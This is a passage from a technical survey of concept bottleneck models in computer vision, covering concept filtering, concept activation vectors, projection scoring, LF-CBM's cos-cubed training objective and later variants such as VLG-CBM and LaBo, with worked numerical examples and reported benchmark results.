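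A string match and a similarity threshold miss different unsuitable concepts, so using both would make sense. For example, a phrase that contains the class name among several other words can have a vector far enough from the name's to pass the threshold, but a string match would find it. Neither method determines how similar a concept can be to the class and still explain it. For the class "car", "four wheels" is acceptable and "a car" is not, but "vehicle" could reasonably be kept or removed.

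Fixed rules also leave near-duplicates. In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) extracted about 20 million noun phrases from image captions and cut them to about 5 million with rules based on LF-CBM's. Comparing every pair of the 20 million phrases would take about 200 trillion comparisons, so the duplicate rule needs a shortcut. Even after filtering, the concepts their model retrieves for an image often overlap. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the top five concepts from one version of the model included "dog costume", "dog coat" and "animal coat". Yamaguchi and colleagues reduce the overlap by running a regression for each image that gives most of the retrieved concepts a weight of zero.

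None of LF-CBM's rules directly tests whether a concept is visible, which helps explain why "loud, rasping voice" stayed on its bird list. The two rules that use images both rely on CLIP's scores, so a concept that CLIP merely associates with birds can pass both. The vocabulary filter that He and colleagues use in V2C-CBM has the same weakness, although it compares phrases with one another instead of applying a fixed cut-off.

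Tapli and colleagues propose to judge the whole list before training instead of one phrase at a time. They score every image on every concept with a model such as CLIP, standardise the scores, and turn each image's K scores into probabilities p₁ to p_K that sum to 1. They then compute the entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

and average it over all images. Entropy is low when a few concepts take most of the probability and high when it is spread evenly, as one would expect for a list unrelated to the pictures. A second version first averages the scores over the images of each class, to test whether the concepts are relevant to the classes as well as present in the images. The highest possible entropy is log K, so lists of very different lengths are hard to compare. A low value also doesn't rule out circular concepts: a list made up of the class names themselves would probably score very well.

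## Scoring concepts by projecting image features onto concept vectors

PCBM and LaBo both score every concept on every image by measuring how far the image's features extend in the direction of the concept's vector.

### Concept vectors from example images

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique of learning a concept vector from images, as a way to explain networks that were already trained. The technique can measure, for example, how much a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. Kim and colleagues ran pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of features apart. The classifier divides the feature space with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the side with the stripes, is called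 a concept activation vector, or CAV. They then calculated whether a small step along this vector would raise the "zebra" score. PCBM uses the same kind of vector to build a new classifier.

For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take 50 images that show it and 50 that do not. They fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the two groups. The vector perpendicular to the boundary becomes the concept vector c_i. The 112 bird concepts therefore require 11,200 labels. They report that a Koh-style bottleneck built on the same frozen network needed about 20 times as many labels to match PCBM's accuracy. With every training image labelled, the Koh-style bottleneck was more accurate than PCBM, at 62.9% against 58.8%.

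Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. Some hyperplane can separate almost any division of 100 points in a space of several hundred dimensions, so an SVM can cleanly separate the example images even if they have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by refitting the vector, typically 500 times, against different random images and keeping only concepts whose measured effect on the class was consistent. PCBM fits only one SVM per concept, so it needs another check, such as testing each SVM on held-out images.

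A CAV also picks up whatever else the example images share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were all pinstripes, which they suggest may be related to the suits and ties CEOs wear. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, list this dependence on the example images among the main limitations of CAVs. It can lead to wrong concept scores when the example images differ from those the model classifies.

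### The projection formula

Given a concept vector c_i, PCBM's score for an image x is

score_i(x) = ⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. As an invented example, let an image have the features f(x) = (3, 4, 5) and let the vector for "stripes" be c₁ = (2, 1, 0). The dot product is 3×2 + 4×1 + 5×0 = 10 and the squared length of c₁ is 4 + 1 = 5, so the score is 2. Geometrically, 2c₁ = (4, 2, 0) is the point closest to f(x) on the line through c₁. An image whose features point away from c₁ gets a negative score.

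The score depends on the length of the concept vector as well as its direction. If c₁ were twice as long, (4, 2, 0), the dot product and the squared length would both be 20, so the score would fall to 1. In an SVM, a wider margin goes with a shorter vector, so concepts that are easy to separate tend to get larger scores. The final layer can compensate by giving these concepts smaller weights, but PCBM penalizes large weights when training that layer, which slightly favors concepts with large scores.

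The formula also omits the constant that sets the position of the SVM's boundary, so a score of zero does not mark where the SVM would switch from "no stripes" to "stripes". A user therefore cannot read a positive score as "present" and a negative one as "absent". Comparing a concept's score on one image with its scores on others is safer. The omission does not affect the predictions, because the final layer has its own constants.

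### Why overlapping vectors give correlated scores

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' formula projects the features onto each concept vector separately, although they describe this step as projecting onto the "concept subspace", the space spanned by all the concept vectors. The two operations are the same only if every pair of concept vectors is orthogonal.

Suppose the example has a second concept, "black and white", with the vector c₂ = (1, 2, 0). Its dot product with f(x) is 11 and its squared length is 5, so its score is 2.2. Adding the two separate projections gives

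2c₁ + 2.2c₂ = (6.2, 6.4, 0).

The closest point to f(x) in the plane of c₁ and c₂ is (3, 4, 0), which is (2/3)c₁ + (5/3)c₂. An orthogonal projection onto the subspace would therefore give the coordinates 0.67 and 1.67 instead of 2 and 2.2. The separate scores are higher because c₁ and c₂ point in similar directions, and each score includes the part they share.

In general, if C is the matrix with one concept vector per row, the coordinates of the orthogonal projection are

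(C Cᵀ)⁻¹ C f(x).

The inverse corrects for overlap between the concept vectors, whereas PCBM's formula divides by their squared lengths instead. With more concepts than features, the inverse does not exist and the coordinates are no longer unique, but PCBM's separate scores are still defined. Both methods lose the third feature in the example, the 5, because its direction is perpendicular to both concept vectors. A pure bottleneck cannot use any part of the features that is perpendicular to all of its concept vectors.

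The cosine between c₁ and c₂ is 0.8. If the features varied independently and by the same amount, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.8 across images. Real features vary together, so the correlation also depends on the data. If the features have covariance matrix Σ, their dot products with two concept vectors have covariance c₁ᵀ Σ c₂, which can be large even when the vectors are orthogonal. For example, if most of the striped things in a dataset are zebras, the scores for "stripes" and "four legs" will be correlated whatever the angle between their vectors.

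Some overlap between concept vectors is reasonable. Kim and colleagues expect the vectors for "brown hair" and "black hair" to be far from orthogonal, since both describe hair. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) points out that the vectors for two unrelated concepts can also be closely aligned. This is harder to justify, since an image can then score high on one concept only because it shows the other.

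Overlap between concept vectors does not necessarily reduce accuracy. As long as no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, the separate scores and the orthogonal coordinates contain the same information, and an unpenalised linear final layer can make the same predictions from either. Overlap affects explanations more. If the scores for "stripes" and "black and white" nearly always rise and fall together, training can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the class scores, so their individual weights are weak evidence of which concept matters.

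Overlap can also make it harder to remove a concept from a model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained PCBMs on images in which one class always appeared with something irrelevant, such as a dog in every image of a table, and tested them on images without it. Setting the irrelevant concept's weight to zero raised average accuracy over ten such cases from 65.6% to 68.6%. Scaling up the remaining weights as well raised it to 75.0%, while retraining on images like those in the test gave 85.9%. The first edit may have had a small effect because other concepts still carried some information about the removed one, but the experiment does not isolate this. The benefit of editing is also uncertain, since *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* generally reproduced the claims about PCBM's accuracy but not the one about editing.

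*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses the overlap by penalizing non-orthogonal vectors when training the CAVs. The resulting vectors made it possible to add or remove one concept without affecting those correlated with it. The drawback is that orthogonal vectors for "brown hair" and "black hair" cannot both point mostly towards hair, so at least one of them must lose part of the phrase's meaning. For related concepts, Kim and colleagues instead suggest training one classifier to distinguish images of the first from images of the second, which produces a vector for the difference between them.

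### Concept vectors from text

When PCBM takes its concept vectors from text, c_i is the text encoder's output for the concept's phrase. Adding a concept then takes almost no work, because it needs no example images.

LaBo, by Yang and colleagues, scores concepts with a dot product. This is the same as PCBM's formula when the phrase vector has length 1, because the denominator is then 1. In the running example, scaling c₁ to length 1 changes the score from 2 to 4.47, the length of the projection. Scaling the image vector to length 1 as well gives 0.63, the cosine of the angle between them.

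These scores differ only in scale. Changing the length of a concept vector multiplies that concept's score by the same factor for every image, and the final layer can undo this by adjusting its weights. Its fixed weights cannot undo a change in the length of an image vector, which multiplies all of that image's scores by the same factor but leaves the order of its concepts unchanged.

Shang and colleagues write PCBM and LaBo as a single formula, a fixed matrix of concept vectors multiplied by the image features. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) also treats several post-hoc designs as fixed sets of directions that differ mainly in where the directions come from. Both papers include LF-CBM in this group, although it learns its directions by training a concept layer.

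LaBo and a text-based PCBM score concepts the same way, so differences in their accuracy must come from the choice of concepts and the design of the final layer. With the same CLIP backbone, a ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues report 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for LaBo and 56.0% for PCBM. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a higher figure for PCBM, 60.0%, which still leaves a gap of about nine points.

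### Labelled images compared with text

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector on three datasets, using CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone. They reported accuracy for CIFAR and, for COCO-Stuff, mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images that contain an object above those without it.

| Dataset | Linear probe | PCBM, labelled images | PCBM, text | Concepts (labelled / text) |
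|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.833 | 170 / 206 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 170 / 527 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 | 170 / 822 |

Text vectors did better on all three datasets and closed between 44% and 50% of the gap to the linear probe. The differences are much larger than the standard errors over ten runs, which are at most 0.005. With PCBM-h, whose residual path bypasses the concepts, the choice of vectors changed the results by at most about one point.

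The labelled vectors represent BRODEN concepts and the text vectors represent ConceptNet terms, so the comparison does not show that text produces better vectors. On CIFAR-10 the two lists are of similar size, so size alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the ConceptNet terms are tied to the class names and include broader categories of the classes, which are very useful for classification. A cleaner test would compare labelled and text vectors for the same 170 BRODEN concepts.

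Even that test would measure only how useful the vectors are for classification. A "whiskers" vector that actually responds to cats would do well on CIFAR-10, and Schmalwasser (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, reports failures of this general kind that accuracy does not reveal. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one way they can arise with text vectors. CLIP's score for a concept reflects both the object itself and surroundings that merely suggest it. The paper proposes a way to separate the two and reports that bottlenecks built with it lose only a little accuracy.

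For specialist concepts such as blue-whitish veils, labelled images are probably the better choice, because CLIP's training captions presumably say much less about them than about familiar concepts such as redness and thorns. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that image-text models for medicine exist but are trained on less data and are less competitive. Their own skin-lesion model uses labelled images for its eight concepts, and its largest weights agree with medical knowledge. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks count towards malignant, while regular streaks and typical pigment networks count towards benign.

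But labelled vectors do not always transfer well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same eight concepts on a second collection of skin lesion images, SIIM-ISIC, where the PCBM scored 0.736 and a linear probe scored 0.821. Random guessing would score 0.5. The gap on HAM10000 was less than 0.02. They describe the PCBM as matching the original model on both datasets, but the SIIM-ISIC result does not support this.

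### Mapping other backbones into CLIP's space

PCBM can use text vectors only when its backbone is CLIP. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) avoids this restriction by learning to map another network's features to CLIP's.

They pass ImageNet's training images through both networks and fit a matrix A and a constant vector b that minimise the average of

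‖A f(x) + b − f_CLIP(x)‖²

over the images. This is ordinary linear regression, and it needs neither class labels nor concept labels. A more flexible mapping might fit better, but Moayeri and colleagues keep it linear so that it changes the content of the features as little as possible. In a test with a different target network, about a fifth of the ImageNet images was enough.

If t is the text vector for a concept, its dot product with the translated features is

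t · (A f(x) + b) = (Aᵀt) · f(x) + t · b.

The translation therefore gives every phrase a concept vector Aᵀt in the original backbone's space, plus a constant that is added to the score. Moayeri and colleagues use the cosine instead of the dot product, which divides all of an image's scores by the length of its translated features. Once they have fitted A and b, they can score any new phrase without further training.

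In a test of the method, networks trained only on ImageNet classified images using the text of the class names. Vision transformers trained without any labels reached 85% when sorting ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories. On handwritten digits and house numbers, most networks were barely better than guessing. One reason is that CLIP also struggled with digits. Another likely reason is that telling digits apart does little to help a network on ImageNet, and the translation can only use distinctions that the backbone's features already contain.

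Moayeri and colleagues also built a concept bottleneck on a standard ResNet-50. They tested it on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10, with human labels for 28 attributes. They used the attribute names as concepts and kept the labels for checking. The bottleneck reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier given the true attribute labels. The test was fairly easy, because the ResNet-50 had been trained on ImageNet and RIVAL10 has only ten classes.

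The attribute labels make it possible to check the concept scores themselves, which most datasets in this field do not allow. The scores averaged 0.8 at predicting whether an attribute was present, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. The scores were most accurate for parts of objects, with some almost perfect, and least accurate for colours. The class predictions were nearly as accurate as those from perfect concept labels, even though the concept scores were well short of perfect. In one error, the model mistook a truck for a ship, and "blue" was the concept that contributed most to the "ship" prediction. The truck stood under a blue sky, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the model associated ships with blue water and sky.

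They also tried training the translation for classification, by moving images close to the text vectors of their ImageNet class names. Compared with the regression, this raised accuracy by about five points on tasks related to ImageNet and lowered it by about 11 points on unrelated ones, such as textures and shapes. A translation trained on class names can discard anything that does not help separate those classes. This is a disadvantage for a bottleneck, whose concepts are often textures, shapes and parts that the class names do not mention.

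Translation lets other backbones use CLIP's text vectors but does not improve those vectors. If a hospital mapped a network trained on skin lesions into CLIP's space, the vector for "blue whitish veils" would still come from CLIP's text encoder. The regression could also lose medical detail that CLIP does not represent, because it is fitted to predict CLIP's image features.

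## Training a layer to reproduce CLIP's concept scores on another backbone

LF-CBM also brings CLIP's scores to other backbones, but where Moayeri and colleagues translate the backbone's features into CLIP's space, LF-CBM adds a layer on top of the backbone with one unit per concept. It trains each unit's output to rise and fall with CLIP's score for that concept across the training images, after which the model no longer needs CLIP.

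### The training objective

Oikarinen and colleagues first compute CLIP's score for every pair of training image and concept. For N images and K concepts, the scores form an N × K matrix P. The entry P_ij is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for image i and concept j, so column j contains the scores for concept j on every image. They also store the backbone's features f(x) for each image x.

The concept layer is a matrix W_c with one row per concept and one column per backbone feature. Its output for an image x is W_c f(x), where f(x) is the backbone's feature vector. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and 2,048 features, so W_c has about 9.2 million weights, which start at random values.

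For concept j, let q_j be the list of the unit's outputs on all N images and p_j the matching column of P. The training objective compares the two lists in three steps:

1. Standardise each list by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Cube every entry.
3. Take the cosine of the two cubed lists.

Writing q̄_j and p̄_j for the standardised lists, the similarity is

sim_j = (q̄_j³ · p̄_j³) / (‖q̄_j³‖ ‖p̄_j³‖).

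Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "cos cubed". An optimiser adjusts W_c to maximise the sum of the K similarities, and training stops when the similarity on validation images starts to fall. LF-CBM's last filter then removes concepts whose validation similarity is below 0.45.

This stage does not use class labels. Each row of W_c affects only its own concept's similarity, so the objective splits into K separate problems, and nothing in it penalizes two units for having similar outputs. If CLIP's scores for two concepts are positively correlated, the outputs of their units probably will be too.

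Standardising means a unit has to match only the pattern of CLIP's scores, not their size. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise the outputs again before fitting the final layer, so a concept score of 2 means two standard deviations above the training average. In one ImageNet photograph of a strainer, the unit for "a hat" had a score of 2.70 and the model predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat. When they set that score to 0, the training average, the prediction changed to "strainer".

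LF-CBM learns the rows of W_c from the backbone's features and CLIP's scores, so CLIP's text vectors affect them only through P. The text vectors could serve as the rows without training only if the backbone were the same CLIP image encoder that produced P. Shang et al. and Rocchi et al. nevertheless group LF-CBM with PCBM and LaBo as methods that use a fixed projection.

Unlike Moayeri's translation, the learned layer requires training a new row for every new phrase. The advantage is that the optimiser can fit each row to its own concept, whereas the translation has to use one mapping for all phrases.

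Later models on the same dataset can reuse the stored CLIP scores and backbone features. This cuts a run from up to 20 hours on one Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics card to under four hours.

### Five images and one concept

To see what the cubing does, suppose CLIP scores five images on "a red head", and two candidate units, A and B, produce the standardised outputs in the table.

| Image | CLIP score | CLIP, standardised | CLIP, cubed | A, standardised | A, cubed | B, standardised | B, cubed |
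|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.75 | 5.36 | 1.75 | 5.36 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −1.25 | −1.95 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 0.19 | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.15 | −1.25 | −1.95 | −0.50 | −0.13 | −1.50 | −3.38 |

CLIP's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so image 1's score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Unit A gives image 1 exactly the right value but puts the other four in the wrong order. Unit B puts images 3, 4 and 5 in the right order but gives its highest output to image 2.

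Without cubing, the cosine between the standardised lists is 0.69 for unit A and 0.68 for unit B, so they look equally good. With cubing, unit A reaches 0.89 and unit B only 0.27. Training would therefore strongly favour unit A, and a concept with a similarity as low as unit B's on validation images would be removed.

This is because cubing raises image 1's share of the squared length of CLIP's standardised list from 61% to 88%, while the combined share of the three middle images falls from 7.5% to about 0.05%. Cubing keeps the sign of each value, so an image with an unusually low score also keeps some influence. Image 5, for example, still accounts for 12%.

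Emphasising the extremes makes sense if CLIP's small differences between ordinary images are mostly noise. However, training then does little to correct a unit's errors on those images. These errors can still affect the final layer's predictions, because that layer uses the concept scores of every image.

### Testing the similarity measure by naming neurons

The method of comparing a unit with a column of P comes from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which names individual units, or neurons, in a trained network. CLIP-Dissect runs a set of images through the network, records how strongly a neuron responds to each one, and chooses the phrase whose column of CLIP scores is most similar to those responses. LF-CBM instead starts with a phrase and trains a neuron to fit it.

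Similarity measures can be tested on neurons whose correct names are known. In the last layer of a classifier, each neuron corresponds to one class. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often each measure picked the right class name out of 1,000 for the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They repeated the test with four sets of images.

| Images used | Plain cosine | Cos cubed | SoftWPMI |
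|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 training set | 8.50% | 31.00% | 46.20% |
| BRODEN | 5.70% | 49.40% | 70.50% |
| ImageNet validation set | 15.90% | 87.40% | 95.00% |
| ImageNet validation set and BRODEN | 11.40% | 85.50% | 95.40% |
| Average | 10.38% | 63.33% | 76.78% |

SoftWPMI was the best of the measures Oikarinen and Weng had tried. It takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and combines CLIP's probabilities that a phrase describes each image, giving slightly more weight to the highest-ranked images. It then subtracts a penalty for phrases that also fit the top images of many other neurons.

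LF-CBM cannot train with SoftWPMI because the measure depends only on how a neuron's outputs rank the images. A tiny change to a weight in W_c usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so SoftWPMI stays the same and gives the optimiser no direction in which to adjust the weight. When two images do swap places, the value jumps. Naming a neuron only requires comparing finished scores, so SoftWPMI works there, but gradient-based training needs a measure that changes smoothly. Cos cubed does, so Oikarinen and colleagues accepted its lower accuracy. The two measures were practically tied, at 0.4523 for cos cubed and 0.4525 for SoftWPMI, when the candidate names were 20,000 common English words and the test measured how close in meaning the chosen word was to the class name.

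Oikarinen and Weng define plain cosine on the raw scores, whereas cos cubed standardises the scores and then cubes them. Standardising matters because CLIP's raw scores are nearly all positive and similar in size. In the five-image example, a useless unit with the same output for every image would have a raw cosine of 0.98 with CLIP's scores. Subtracting the mean removes this problem, but the test does not show how much of the rise from 10% to 63% comes from that step and how much from cubing.

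A measure that can recognise a good neuron may still be a poor training target, because training can produce high scores in ways that no existing neuron does. CLIP-Dissect named the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons using only CIFAR-100 images, which include no birds. It identified the little blue heron partly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful for naming, but the risk in training is that a unit can match CLIP's pattern for a concept on images that do not contain it.

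### Asking people whether the units match their names

In a study added after the conference version of their paper, Oikarinen and colleagues had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the trained units. For each of the 4,505 concept units in the ImageNet model, three raters saw the concept's name and the ten validation images with the highest output. They rated how much they agreed that the name described the images accurately, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

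For comparison, raters judged the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50 backbone. These neurons come without names, so their names came from CLIP-Dissect.

| | LF-CBM concept units | Ordinary ResNet-50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| "Agree" or "strongly agree" | 76.4% | 65.2% |
| "Disagree" or "strongly disagree" | 13.5% | 20.1% |
| Average rating by four of the paper's authors, blind, on a subset | 3.66 | 3.30 |

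The difference is far larger than the standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02, and the blind ratings show a difference in the same direction. But the comparison is uneven because the concept units had already passed LF-CBM's filters, including the one that removes poorly trained units, while the ResNet-50 neurons were unselected. An ordinary neuron with a clear meaning can also get a low rating because CLIP-Dissect chose a bad name for it.

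A more basic limitation is that the raters saw only each unit's top ten images out of 50,000. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so all ten could easily come from one class. Suppose a unit named "stripes" responds only to zebras. Its top ten images would all show stripes, and the raters would agree with the name even though the unit doesn't respond to tigers or striped shirts.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) makes this point formally. In a study of this kind, the score is the share of highly activating images that show the concept, and no other images affect it. The paper calls this "recall" because it treats the concept name as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. For a user who treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, the score is closer to precision among the highest activations. *CoSy* (2024) likewise objects that the most activating images represent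 only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour. A concept bottleneck uses the whole range, since its final layer multiplies every score, including middling and negative ones, by a weight.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as LF-CBM, proposes a stricter test that measures the correlation between a neuron's output and the presence of the concept across all images. Labelling every image for one neuron and one name would cost about $600 with three raters. Showing raters mainly the images that most affect the correlation, and combining their ratings with Bayes' rule, cuts this about 150-fold, to roughly $4. At that price, testing all 4,505 concept units would cost around $18,000.

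They also measured how often Mechanical Turk raters were wrong. Even for clear concepts such as "lizard", about 13% of the ratings disagreed with the true label. Such errors do limited harm to an average over thousands of units, but they matter much more for a rare concept, because mistaken "yes" answers can outnumber the images that show it.

### Labels from an object detector

The raters judged how well a unit matches its name, but the unit was trained only to match CLIP's scores. If CLIP gives high scores to the wrong images, a perfectly trained unit will too. Several later designs therefore keep the trained concept layer but change what it learns from.

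Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replace CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes an image and a list of phrases and draws boxes around the regions that match. They generate the phrases with LF-CBM's method and then proceed as follows:

1. For each training image, they give the detector the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. The detector returns boxes, each with a confidence value.
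2. They discard boxes below a confidence threshold. A concept gets the label 1 for the image if at least one of its boxes remains, and 0 otherwise.
3. They remove any concept that has no box in any image.
4. They train the concept layer to predict these labels with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. As extra training examples, they crop images to a randomly chosen box and label the crop with that box's concept alone.

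The target is now a yes or no for each image, whereas cos cubed only measures whether the pattern over the whole dataset is right. A box also shows where the detector found the concept, so a person can check the label. Concepts such as "loud music", which Srivastava and colleagues found in LF-CBM's list, should drop out because there is nothing to draw a box around. Tapli and colleagues consider this filtering a limitation because it also excludes context and abstract relations that can matter for recognising a scene.

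Srivastava and colleagues compared the two designs with a final layer that used only five concepts per class on average.

| Backbone | Dataset | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 53.51% | 75.79% |
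| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 60.30% | 73.15% |

The gains are large, especially on birds, but they tend to shrink when the final layer is allowed to use more concepts. With the CLIP backbone, the ImageNet results are 62.24% and 62.70%, averaged over six limits between 5 and 30 concepts per class.

However, higher accuracy does not show that the units detect their concepts better, because the detector's labels contain information about the class. The detector checks each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If the language model listed "a curved beak" for one species but not another, every photograph of the second species gets a 0 for that concept, even if the beak is curved. A unit can therefore reduce its training loss by learning which species have the concept on their lists, which would also help the final layer predict the species. Koh's bird labels had a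 similar problem after the majority vote within each species. Running the detector for every concept on every image would avoid this but take far more computation.

Another reason for caution is that a concept layer with random, untrained weights did much better than LF-CBM on birds. With the ResNet-18 backbone and the same limit of five concepts per class, it reached 68.91% accuracy, compared with 53.51% for LF-CBM. Evidently, the features of a network trained on these species support accurate predictions even from directions with no meaning.

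*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind LF-CBM, trains the image side of its model on yes-or-no labels from another detector, OWLv2, which again checks only for the concepts of the image's class. It still uses cos cubed to train a second concept layer, which scores text, by comparing each text's scores across all concepts with similarities from a sentence encoder. With the limit of five concepts, the model averages 71.08% on four benchmarks, about 2.5 points more than VLG-CBM. Both concept layers are also trained directly on the classification task, so the labels alone may not explain the difference.

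### Squared error and a two-layer network

Tapli and colleagues keep scores from a model such as CLIP as the target but change the layer and the loss. In their framework, CBM-Suite, the concept layer is a small network with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They add the ReLU so that the whole model cannot reduce to a linear probe. They standardise the target scores and train the network to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and those scores.

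Squared error does not give extra weight to the strongest images. If a unit's outputs are also standardised, the average squared difference equals

2 − 2r,

where r is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. In the five-image example this gives 0.625 for unit A and 0.65 for unit B, so squared error would hardly distinguish them. CBM-Suite therefore requires a closer fit on ordinary images and puts less pressure on a unit to find the clearest examples. Tapli and colleagues do not compare the two losses with everything else held fixed, so it is unclear which gives better concept scores.

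They compare different sources of target scores, which few other papers have done. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, accuracy was 89.16% with scores from CLIP, 90.12% with scores from SigLIP (a similar model) and 85.56% with scores from SAIL. A linear probe reached 91.30%. With a stronger backbone, Perception Encoder, the same three sources gave 95.84%, 96.14% and 93.56%. Changing the backbone generally mattered more than changing the source of the scores. The final layer can classify well even from inaccurate concept scores, so these figures do not show which source labels the concepts most accurately.

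### Training without CLIP

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* objects in principle to using CLIP's scores as training targets. A layer trained this way describes an existing classifier using CLIP's measure of similarity, which may differ from what the classifier has learned. The layer can also inherit CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to be misled by text in an image.

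The paper's alternative uses a text encoder that has learned only from text. Training goes as follows:

1. Encode the phrase "an image of a ..." for every class name.
2. Pass an image through the frozen classifier and record both its features and its predicted probability for each class.
3. Use a small trainable network to map the features to a vector in the text encoder's space.
4. Turn the similarities between this vector and the class phrases into probabilities, and adjust the small network until they match the classifier's own.

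Training needs no image labels because the target is the classifier's own prediction. After training, the score for a concept is the cosine similarity between the mapped image vector and the encoded concept. The final layer needs no training, because its weight for each concept and class is the similarity between their text embeddings.

The mapping preserves the classifier's behaviour well. Across 40 networks, replacing the original output layer with class phrases lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 0.2 points on average. The concept bottleneck built on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 73.9%, which the paper compares with 67.5% for LF-CBM on CLIP's ResNet-50. A fairer comparison is with LF-CBM's own result on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which was 71.95% with a sparse final layer and 74.09% without one. On this backbone, the CLIP-free design therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy.

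The concept scores are harder to interpret because the small network receives only class names and class probabilities during training, with no signal about whether an individual image shows a concept. If the classifier recognises an image as a zebra, training moves the image's embedding towards that of the word "zebra". "Stripes" may then score highly because the text encoder places the two words close together, so a zebra whose stripes are hidden could get much the same score.

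The paper's dumbbell example fits both explanations. The concept with the highest contribution was "lift arm on the side", which the paper takes as evidence that the classifier learned to associate dumbbells with the arms in its training photographs. The text encoder could also have produced the association from language alone, since people often write about lifting dumbbells. Comparing the scores of dumbbell photographs with and without an arm would help distinguish them.

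## Choosing a small set of concepts

Filtering out unsuitable phrases can still leave a long list. LaBo has the most to cut because GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class. Yang and colleagues choose k phrases from each class's own pool, with k = 50 by default, and combine them into one list for the whole dataset. LF-CBM keeps its whole filtered list, but its final layer gives most concepts a weight of zero. Kazmierczak and colleagues rely on experts to choose the concepts.

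### What LaBo looks for in a phrase

Yang and colleagues want each phrase to apply to only a few classes (discriminability) and the k phrases for a class to describe different aspects of it (coverage).

To measure discriminability, they average the dot product between a phrase's vector and the vectors of a class's training images. Call this average Sim(y, c) for class y and phrase c. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives shares that add up to 1:

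p(y | c) = Sim(y, c) / Σ Sim(y′, c).

The discriminability score is the negative entropy of these shares,

D(c) = Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The score reaches its maximum of 0 when one class has the whole share, and its minimum when all classes have equal shares.

Suppose a dataset contains badgers, foxes and wolves, and the phrase "black-and-white striped fur" has mean similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to them. The shares are 0.429, 0.286 and 0.286, and D is −1.079. A phrase equally similar to all three animals scores −log 3, or −1.099, which is the worst possible value. The striped-fur phrase is 50% more similar to badgers than to the other animals, yet its score is less than 2% of the way from the worst value to the best.

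These differences are small because CLIP's similarities lie in a narrow range well above zero, so even an unrelated class gets a sizeable share of the total. The differences shrink further as the number of classes grows. On ImageNet, a phrase with a similarity of 0.30 to one class and 0.20 to the other 999 would score only about 0.0001 higher than a phrase equally similar to every class.

The formula also doesn't depend on which class the phrase came from. Suppose GPT-3 wrote "black-and-white striped fur" about badgers, but CLIP matches it mainly to zebras. D(c) would still be high, and the phrase could be selected as a badger concept.

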